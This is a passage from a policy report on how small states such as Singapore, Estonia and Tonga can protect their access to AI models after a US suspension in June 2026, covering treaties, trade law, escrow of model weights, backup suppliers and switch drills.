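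Adding a second supplier takes the least work at the start. If the government in the example tested every service on two models before launch, it might spend an extra week on each, or 12 weeks of work in total. Moving all the services after a cutoff would take 72 weeks of work.

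## Can a treaty guarantee access?

An AI company can't promise to disobey its own government, so only that government can guarantee continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise small states to seek the kind of standing assurances that countries negotiate for energy and defence supplies. They suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. They also recommend that contracts with companies include notice and time to switch, and a treaty could include these terms too.

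| Element | What a treaty could require | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | A list of the dangers that justify a suspension | The US government published no criteria |
| Notice | 48 hours' warning, except in an emergency | None |
| Consultation | A named official who answers other governments within a day | Officials negotiated only with Anthropic |
| Exemptions | Continued service for hospitals and cyber-defence agencies that passed a check beforehand | The first list of exempt organisations was entirely American |
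| Time to switch | Older models stay available for 90 days | Older models stayed available, but nothing required it |
| Remedy | Independent review within 30 days | Customers abroad had nowhere to appeal |

Notice is probably the hardest of these to get, because a government worried about a dangerous model may refuse to wait. It might accept exemptions more readily, because it is not worried about a hospital that it checked a year earlier.

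### Trade rules for services

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), although some very small states, such as Nauru and Kiribati, do not. The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services that a company in one country supplies to a customer in another. For example, a ministry in Tonga buys such a service when it sends prompts to a model in Virginia. The WTO's 1991 list of service sectors has no entry for AI, but data processing is fairly close. The United States has opened its computer services market to foreign suppliers.

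GATS was designed mainly to stop governments from keeping foreign services out. Members promise to let foreign suppliers into the sectors they have opened, but they make no general promise to let their own companies sell abroad. The WTO's older agreement on goods does forbid most export bans. On paper, a small state therefore has a stronger claim to American chips than to American AI services.

A company might still have a case. Suppose a Singaporean firm sells security software in the United States, and an American competitor was on the list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 from 26 June. Singapore's government could argue that the United States was treating the Singaporean firm worse than a local one in a sector the United States had opened. The government couldn't make that argument for a Singaporean hospital, which sells nothing in the United States.

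Even a good claim would face the security exception. GATS lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The agreement on goods has nearly the same wording. The United States has long maintained that these words leave the decision entirely to the government taking the action.

### The 2019 ruling on Russian transit

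A WTO panel rejected that view in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping goods from Ukraine bound for Kazakhstan and other countries from crossing Russian territory by road and rail. The panel ruled that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It counted armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state as emergencies.

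Russia could largely decide what its essential security interests were and how to protect them. But it had to act in good faith, and its measures had to be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won the case because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in crisis since 2014.

By this test, a weakness in a model's safeguards looks more like a defective product than an emergency in international relations. A country on good terms with Washington could probably defeat the security defence but might gain nothing from winning. Two small states, Norway and Switzerland, complained to the WTO in 2018 about American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States defended on security grounds. Panels rejected that defence in December 2022. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington had blocked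 new appointments. The appeal left both rulings without legal effect.

The WTO is also too slow for a cutoff like the one in June. That suspension lasted 18 days, and even in urgent cases a member normally has to allow 20 days for talks before it can ask for a panel.

A country that wins a WTO case gets no compensation for past losses, only permission to retaliate if the other side doesn't comply. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a GATS case in 2005 over American restrictions on online gambling. The United States did not comply, so in 2007 WTO arbitrators let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, though it had asked for $3.4 billion. More than a decade later, the two countries had still not settled the dispute.

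### Singapore and New Zealand

Some small states have agreed to stricter rules with each other. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Agreement on Trade in Essential Supplies with Singapore* describes a treaty that took effect on 17 July 2026. During a crisis, neither government may restrict exports to the other of certain goods, including food, fuels and medical equipment. The two countries began with a non-binding declaration in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and took about six years to bring a binding agreement into force.

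The promise is credible mainly because Singapore and New Zealand each need the other to keep it. Singapore imports more than 90 percent of its food. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and gets much of its fuel from Singapore.

The treaty covers goods, so it doesn't protect an AI service, and neither country makes frontier models. But two small states could use a similar clause for computing power. If Singapore rented backup machines in New Zealand, New Zealand could promise not to take them over for its own ministries in an emergency.

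The United States would have less reason to sign such a treaty, because it needs far less from either country. A small state might have to offer a political concession instead, as Nauru did when it gave Australia a veto over some of its own foreign agreements in return for banking services.

### What current AI arrangements promise

Several recent arrangements deal with AI directly, but none of them guarantees access to a model.

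| Arrangement | Wording on access | Does it bind a government to keep supplying? |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | Members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" | No |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | Members "intend to work together" to "expand access to AI compute" | No |
| US export packages | Approved packages "may receive" priority in export licensing | No |
| US and UAE partnership | Large supplies of American chips, subject to US approval | No public guarantee |
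| Manchester Compact | None in the four published principles | No text to sign yet |

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. Singapore was one of the seven countries to sign its declaration in December 2025. In *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, Kertai (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership.

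In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise only to try to provide access. The declaration doesn't define a "trusted partner" or set up a procedure for complaints. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is even vaguer, since it concerns industry partnerships and investment and commits no government to supply anything.

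The wording soon proved to give members little protection. The EU joined on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had by then been offline for 13 days, and the next day Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations only. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. Singapore had been a member for 11 months when the United States singled it out in the chip rule of November 2026.

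Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, presented the restrictions as protection for other countries. He told the June summit that Washington was managing releases carefully so that friends and partners did not "get attacked or compromised" (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). He may well have been sincere, but his explanation also means that the US government sees no contradiction between partnership and withholding a model.

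In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean considers the group the best-placed initiative of its kind, although it had produced few tangible results after eight months. He warns that it will fail to keep countries away from Chinese technology if members see no clear benefits. This gives small members a reasonable argument for requesting firmer commitments.

The G7's "trusted partners" scheme deals more directly with models. The scheme, which G7 leaders discussed in June, would give partners outside the United States access to advanced American models for cyber-defence. iTnews reports that the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters to a small state because a scheme for companies might admit a large bank in Zurich but leave out the Swiss government.

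### Export packages and the UAE

The United States is also trying to sell complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications abroad, under a July 2025 executive order. The Federal Register (2025) notice requires companies to name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and run the data centres. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies in November 2026. The programme now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

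Most of the official benefits go to the sellers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, approved packages may get help with promotion, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing. A small state that buys one may get its chips sooner, but it can't be sure the licence will last, because BIS can suspend or revoke any licence without notice under the general export regulations.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the US government should use the programme as economic statecraft, rather than approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That could include a guarantee of continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski want buyers to insist on enforceable promises of continuity and on a right to buy a substitute if supply stops. The programme's packages give buyers a good opportunity to ask for these terms, because the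 United States wants the sale and has officials promoting it.

The United Arab Emirates has probably come closest to trading cooperation for access. In May 2025 it announced an AI partnership with the United States that included plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. According to the White House's summary, the UAE agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Chatham House says the UAE used its money, energy and location to get substantial concessions.

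Those concessions came slowly. G42, the UAE's main AI company, did not get American permission to buy a large batch of advanced chips until November 2025. Despite the partnership, the UAE also lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, along with everyone else. If a country that can finance American data centres got no exemption, Tonga could hardly expect one from a similar partnership.

### What members give up

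The UAE's access depended on limiting its ties with China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 removed Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In February 2026, G42 announced an assurance framework to meet Pax Silica's compliance requirements, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

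Members of the Pax Silica Declaration promise to cooperate against dumping and overcapacity, two common complaints about Chinese industry, though the declaration doesn't name China. They also agree that protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" is important. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the group as a way to promote American technology and contain Chinese technology. Signatories of the AI Opportunity Partnership support "pro-innovation" regulation, which could make it awkward for them to impose strict rules on American providers.

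None of this explicitly forbids a member from using a Chinese open-weight model. But a small state that relied on Kimi K3 as its backup might come under pressure to give it up. If it did so in return for a promise to "endeavor" to provide access, it could end up less secure. Chatham House describes full alignment as a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to supply, and warns that alignment can exclude a country from the rival's technology.

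### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to agree an international "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles, none of which is about access: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

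The plan could still help small states indirectly. If developers reported incidents quickly to all governments, a ministry might hear about a problem with a model before the model became unavailable. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would help governments that can't test models themselves.

The negotiators could add a modest clause on access, such as a duty to tell other governments why a model has been withdrawn and what would restore access. No G20 country has fewer than 10 million people, so small states would have to ask a member to propose the clause. The African Union and the EU, both members, would be obvious candidates.

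### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Two older guarantees are stronger than any of these arrangements because they include physical reserves. The first is a store of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, keeps in eastern Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to power a large city for three years. Donors including the United States, the EU, Kuwait and Norway gave about $150 million to set it up.

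A country can buy from the IAEA's uranium bank if its normal supply has failed, it can't get fuel elsewhere, and it meets the agency's conditions on inspections. It pays the market price. The head of the IAEA decides whether to approve the sale, using criteria that member states agreed in advance. Kazakhstan hosts the uranium but doesn't own it or choose who gets it.

The uranium bank is credible because the IAEA already owns the uranium. A government that falls out with a customer can stop its own deliveries, but it can't take back what is in the bank. However, setting up the bank took nine years, from the IAEA board's approval in December 2010 to the last delivery of uranium in December 2019.

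### How oil importers share a shortage

The second guarantee dates from 1974, after Arab producers had cut oil exports and embargoed several countries. A group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed to share oil in an emergency. Members that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. If one member loses more than 7 percent of its normal supply, it must absorb the first 7 percent by using less, and the others must help cover the rest of the loss. A country that normally uses 100,000 barrels a day and loses 20,000 would cut its use by 7,000 and could claim 13,000.

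The members have never used this sharing formula. Sweden, which then had about eight million people, asked for help under it in 1979, but the agency didn't activate it. Members have preferred to release oil from their stocks together, as they did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This puts more oil on the world market but doesn't reserve any for a particular small country.

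The stocks have been more reliable than the sharing promise, partly because other members can check that they exist. Members also have a reason to keep their word, since any of them could need help next. Even the United States benefited in 2005, when European fuel replaced some of what its damaged refineries couldn't produce.

The oil system was also mainly an agreement among buyers, who didn't need the exporters' permission. Small states could make a similar agreement to share computing capacity for AI. Suppose ten countries of equal size run the same open-weight model, and a fire destroys one country's data centre. If the other nine split its requests, each would have about 11 percent more work and would need enough spare capacity to handle it. Sharing would help less if all ten lost access to a closed model on the same day, unless their own machines could handle the extra demand.

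### Weights in escrow

The closest AI equivalent of the uranium bank would be a neutral party that holds the weights of closed models in escrow and releases them only under agreed conditions. Software companies already put source code in escrow so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt.

A provider could deposit an encrypted copy of its weights with an international organisation. A treaty would list when the organisation could use them, such as after a bankruptcy or a suspension without published reasons. The organisation would then run the model on its own machines and answer requests from member governments, which would never receive the weights.

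The organisation would need computers ready at all times. Under the earlier cost assumptions for Kimi K3, a 64-chip cluster would cost about $1.6 million a year. Ten members could share it for $160,000 each, but it would serve only their most important users.

The US government would have to agree to all of this in advance, since it could block the deposit with another letter. The provider would also worry about theft. Even if both agreed, the government would be very unlikely to let the organisation run a model it had just withdrawn as dangerous.

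A model might be accepted for escrow once it had been on sale for six months without a serious incident. At the pace of progress METR measured, such a model would handle tasks about a third as long as the newest one could. It would not be much better than the best open-weight models, which have recently trailed closed ones by three to seven months. For now, escrow would therefore add little to a stock of downloaded weights. It would become much more valuable if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights.

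Small states can protect downloaded model weights through a treaty that the United States does not sign. Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter that part of the building without Estonia's permission. The two countries could store an open-weight model there on the same terms, with chips to run it. The backup would survive a disaster or an attack in Estonia, although the government would still need a working connection to Luxembourg to use it.

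### Is a breakable promise worth having?

A producer state that sees a serious threat will probably restrict access even if a treaty forbids it. In June the US government took away a model that its own companies were using, so a treaty with Iceland is unlikely to have stopped it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics. That would also make it harder to challenge a broken promise.

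Stanford FSI considers a bargain in which the United States offers assured access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. It finds that other countries often don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. The next president also might not honour the bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, despite its long alliance with Washington, because such assurances are never fully credible.

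Covid-19 vaccine exports offer some evidence on both sides. In March 2021 Italy, with the EU's approval, blocked about 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine from going to Australia, a friendly country, because Europe was short of doses. But the EU had published its export rules beforehand, so Australia could find out why it lost the shipment. The rules exempted COVAX and many poorer or neighbouring countries, which allowed many small states to keep their supplies, and the EU approved nearly all the export requests it received.

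A similar exemption for AI could place very little burden on a producer state. The US government had no dispute with Iceland's cyber-defence agency in June. If a treaty had required officials to consult a list of approved foreign agencies before sending the letter, they could have exempted Iceland's in a few minutes. Anyone who left it out would have had to decide to break the treaty and then explain that decision to Iceland and perhaps to Congress.

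The exemption would work only if the provider could identify the exempt users, as Anthropic could with the organisations on the list of 26 June. A small state should therefore register its essential users with both the provider and the US government before a crisis.

A treaty can help a small state that would otherwise be caught by US restrictions aimed at others, even if Washington could break it. Most small states are more likely to be in this position than to be targets themselves. A treaty offers much less to a state that Washington is deliberately punishing, because the US government has then already decided that harming that state is worth some damage to its own reputation.

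## Which mix of protections suits which small state?

A treaty takes years to negotiate and may fail when a country needs it, so each small state also has to decide how to spend its own money. Some advisers want countries to build their own models, others want them to align closely with one producer state, and others want them to hedge by using several suppliers. Still others think most countries should accept their dependence and focus on using foreign AI well.

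### Building a national model

Leicht makes the best argument for building a domestic frontier model, which is that no other strategy guarantees access to one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded while Fable 5 was offline, he described every alternative as a bet, for example that open-weight developers will keep up or that the best models will become a cheap commodity. He doubts, however, that any finance ministry would pay for a domestic model.

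*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country that spent $100 million on a training run this year would need to spend $350 million next year and more than $1.2 billion the year after to keep pace. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A year of spending at that rate would come close to Estonia's annual economic output.

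Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build a model as good as last year's, but it can usually download a newer one for free.

National projects also tend to leave a country dependent on foreign, mostly American, companies. The share of projects in the CNAS index with no disclosed foreign partner did rise from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, though some may have undisclosed partners. Of the 25 model projects with a disclosed base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. About 40 percent of all model projects train from scratch, but most of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's size. Stanford FSI finds that many national efforts also lack clear funding and technical expertise.

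A small state still has a good reason to adapt an open-weight model to a language that foreign companies neglect. Doing so costs millions of dollars rather than billions, and the adapted model can be useful without matching frontier models.

### Aligning with one producer state

Chatham House sees speed and stability as the main benefits of alignment. It thinks alignment makes most sense for countries that face serious security threats, have few engineers, or are already close to one of the two producer states. Many small states meet at least one of these conditions. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* adds that countries tend to join American-led arrangements by default if they have not built an alternative.

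Leicht proposes "compute-for-access" deals as a way to get more out of alignment. A country hosts a data centre for an AI company that is short of computing power, and in return the company promises to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington then planned a restriction, the company would have its own reason to lobby for an exemption, because it wouldn't want to break the contract. Leicht prefers deals with companies because the US government can bring unrelated disputes into a deal between governments, as it did when it brought up food standards during technology talks with Britain in December 2025.

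However, few small states could make an attractive offer. Leicht suggests offering about a gigawatt of capacity, ready within one to two years. A gigawatt data centre running all year would use about as much electricity as Estonia. Norway, unlike Malta, has enough power to try.

Equal treatment wouldn't have restored Fable 5 in June either, because American customers had lost it too. Leicht accepts this, and thinks access to restricted models such as Mythos depends more on meeting American security standards, including limits on ties with China.

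### Hedging, or accepting dependence

Hedging suits AI because the technology changes quickly. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) argues that leads vanish within months, so a country should secure access to the best models wherever they appear. Chatham House recommends setting money aside and agreeing terms with alternative suppliers before a crisis. It also prefers foreign open models to foreign closed ones, but notes that relying on open models is still a form of dependence.

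Making American, European and Chinese AI products work together takes skilled staff. Chatham House warns that mixing them can also make all three sides suspicious, especially in defence and critical infrastructure. It names Singapore and Japan as countries with the resources for this strategy. Most Pacific islands don't have those resources.

Leicht and Ball (2026) say in *The Race Worth Winning* that countries without frontier companies can still compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism would be a mistake* (2026) warns against pursuing self-sufficiency. In the institute's full paper, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) argue that countries that deploy AI quickly will gain a lasting advantage.

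Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If prices keep falling at that rate, work that costs $100,000 this year will cost about $7,700 next year, and a government that spends heavily on its own machines now may regret it.

The weakness of this strategy is that adoption makes an interruption more harmful. The Tony Blair Institute seems to recognise this, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that it also wants countries to have some domestic computing for critical functions.

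These strategies overlap. Nearly every small state already depends on foreign AI and can't build a frontier model, so in practice it chooses how much to spend on a fallback and which suppliers to combine.

### When two suppliers count as one

A second supplier protects a country only from events that leave that supplier running. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable for its own reasons a share *p* of the time, and a common cause stops both for a share *c*. The share of time when the country has neither is:

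*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*²

If two suppliers are each down 2 percent of the time, independently of each other, both are down at once only 0.04 percent of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. If a common cause also stops both 1 percent of the time, that rises to about 1.04 percent, or 91 hours a year.

Two American providers would be down together for about that 1 percent of the time if a US order stopped both for 18 days once every five years. The five-year interval is a guess, because no order has yet stopped several American providers at once.

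A stored open-weight model doesn't share this weakness. Suppose a small team runs it badly, and its own faults take it down 5 percent of the time. A local power failure or a fault in the switching software stops both it and the American service 0.1 percent of the time. The American service is down about another 3 percent of the time because of its own failures and US orders.

| Suppliers | Common cause | Time with neither | Hours a year |
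|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated suppliers, each down 2% of the time | None | 0.04% | 3.5 |
| Two American providers, each down 2% | 1% | 1.04% | 91 |
| Two better American providers, each down 1% | 1% | 1.01% | 88 |
| One American provider and a stored open model | 0.1% | 0.25% | 22 |

Making both American providers twice as reliable cuts downtime by only about three hours a year, while replacing one of them with a badly run local model cuts it by 69 hours. The local model's answers will often be worse, but it keeps the service running.

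Buying one model from two cloud companies gives even less protection than the second row suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost access at the same time because the order applied to Anthropic.

An American and a Chinese service are less likely to fail together than two services from the same country, but a crisis over Taiwan could affect both, and a broken cable would cut off both. A financial crisis could hit several AI companies at once, since they rely heavily on investors' money. Woodward and Rogoyski expect buyers would probably take over any that failed, but prices and the pace of new releases could change.

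The US government might also restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. After reports in July 2026 that it was considering this, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies defended open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski see this risk as another reason to keep copies of the weights and machines to run them.

### The layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining protections, which they call layers. For important services, they want at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback, ideally run on machines inside the country. They describe their cost estimates for some layers as indicative orders of magnitude.

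| Layer | Their estimate | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at home for open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Evidence: tests show useful models three to seven months behind |
| Legal control of data and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Mostly judgment |
| An open model adapted to a national language | Less than $10 million per model | Some evidence, such as Ticino's translations |
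| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Judgment about how much is enough |
| Guarantees from producer states | No estimate | Judgment: no small state is known to have one for AI |
| Regional pooling | No estimate | Evidence from medicines and supercomputers, but not from an AI cutoff |
| Basic computer security | No estimate | Strong evidence from past attacks |

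The figures are too high to be useful to the smallest states. Even $10 million is about 2 percent of Tonga's yearly economic output. The 64-chip cluster for Kimi K3 would cost about $3.2 million to buy, so a government that protects only its own essential services can start below the bottom of the range.

Britain's experience suggests that the technical layers provide a fallback rather than reliable access. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing, and public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold within a year, but British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

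Woodward and Rogoyski think spending on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training a model. Past attacks support this judgment well. The right balance between machines, staff and diplomacy is much less certain, because there has been only one worldwide suspension to learn from.

### Rehearsing the switch

Woodward and Rogoyski also want organisations to test regularly whether they can move security-critical work from an API to an open-weight model run in their own country. The best evidence for such drills comes from other infrastructure. Matsu could switch to a radio link when both its cables failed in 2025, while Tonga's satellite backup was not ready when it was needed in 2022.

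An office should begin by collecting past requests with answers that staff have checked. If a model gets 90 percent right, the margin of error is about four percentage points with 200 requests and about eight with 50, so a test with only 50 could miss a serious fall in quality.

To test the backup, an engineer blocks the main service during working hours. The office records how long the switch takes, how many answers are wrong and how much work is still waiting that evening. It should set a pass mark beforehand, or managers will be tempted to call any result acceptable. It should also practise switching back, since staff may need to correct the weaker model's work.

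The engineer should block every supplier that the same event could cut off. An agency that switches from Claude to ChatGPT has rehearsed for the June suspension, but not for an order that covers all American providers.

### A rich hub: Singapore

We assume that Singapore can spend tens of millions of dollars a year and has plenty of engineers. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) reports that the country has more than 70 data centres and 25 undersea cables, and hosts both American and Chinese technology firms. Singapore is therefore unlikely to lose its connection completely. It is more likely to get a new model late, as it did with Mythos, or to wait for a licence to buy chips.

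Singapore's first purchase should be a long lease on chips already in the country, with guaranteed priority over other customers in an emergency. A lease probably avoids the licence requirement for sales because no hardware is transferred. At the earlier cost estimates, 64 chips would cost about 26 cents per inhabitant a year, and Singapore could afford many times that number of chips. The lease would also fit the country's current policy, which *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes as emphasising wider use of AI and resilient access to computing.

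Singapore should store both a Chinese and an American open-weight model. The Chinese one is currently better, but using it in the power grid could complicate the chip talks with Washington. Singapore can leave training frontier models to others and use British and American test results for models it can't access.

As a drill, the central bank could ask each large bank to run its customer assistant on the fallback for one working day every three months. The switch should happen while customers are in the middle of a task, such as an identity check, because moving unfinished tasks to the fallback is the hardest part and a test that starts at midnight would miss it.

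### An EU member: Estonia

Suppose Estonia wants to protect 12 public services and can spend about $2 million a year. The most likely interruption to its AI access is commercial, such as a price rise or a model being retired with 60 days' notice. A US order covering both OpenAI and Google is less likely, but would do more damage because Estonia's schools use both.

Estonia should first buy the eight-chip system for a smaller model, which would cost about 24 cents per inhabitant a year. For now, it can buy the chips without a licence. It could put half of them in Luxembourg, beside its backup of government data, and keep Kimi K3 on a disk. If drills showed that the smaller model wasn't good enough, Estonia could instead buy a full Kimi K3 cluster for about $1.15 per inhabitant a year.

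Estonia can use LUMI, the shared supercomputer in Finland, to adapt models to the Estonian language. It should let the EU bargain over market access. It should seek access to restricted cybersecurity models through NATO, which probably helped Iceland get access. These models matter to Estonia because it suffered a major cyberattack in 2007 and, according to RSIS, builds AI into its cyber-defences.

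A drill should block OpenAI and Google at the same time. Schools could try this for a day at little risk, and ministries could then move two or three services at a time until all 12 had run on the Estonian system. Once a year, engineers should also cut the connection to Luxembourg to check that the half of the system in Estonia can work on its own.

### A small island: Tonga

We assume that Tonga has two services that rely on AI, one of them in its main hospital, and can pay an engineer to spend half their time on both. A broken cable is the most likely cause of an interruption. The cable outages of 2019 and 2022 lasted more than seven weeks in total, or about 1.8 percent of the time since the start of 2019.

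Tonga should first buy two single-chip machines for a smaller open-weight model, one at the hospital and one in a government building on higher ground. At the earlier prices, the machines and power would cost about $31,000 a year and the engineer's time another $50,000, or 81 cents per inhabitant in total. An ordinary backup generator can run either machine. The government should also pay to keep a small satellite service active, with part of the capacity reserved for the hospital.

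Tonga should leave large models, detailed testing and contract negotiations to a regional group. It could ask Australia or New Zealand to run a bigger fallback model for the Pacific, which Tonga could use whenever the cable or satellite link works.

The hospital could hold its drill each October, before the cyclone season. Staff would disconnect the cable for four hours and use the local machine, then send a few requests over the satellite link. For the last hour the engineer would turn off the local machine too, because a large disaster could destroy it and leave doctors without AI.
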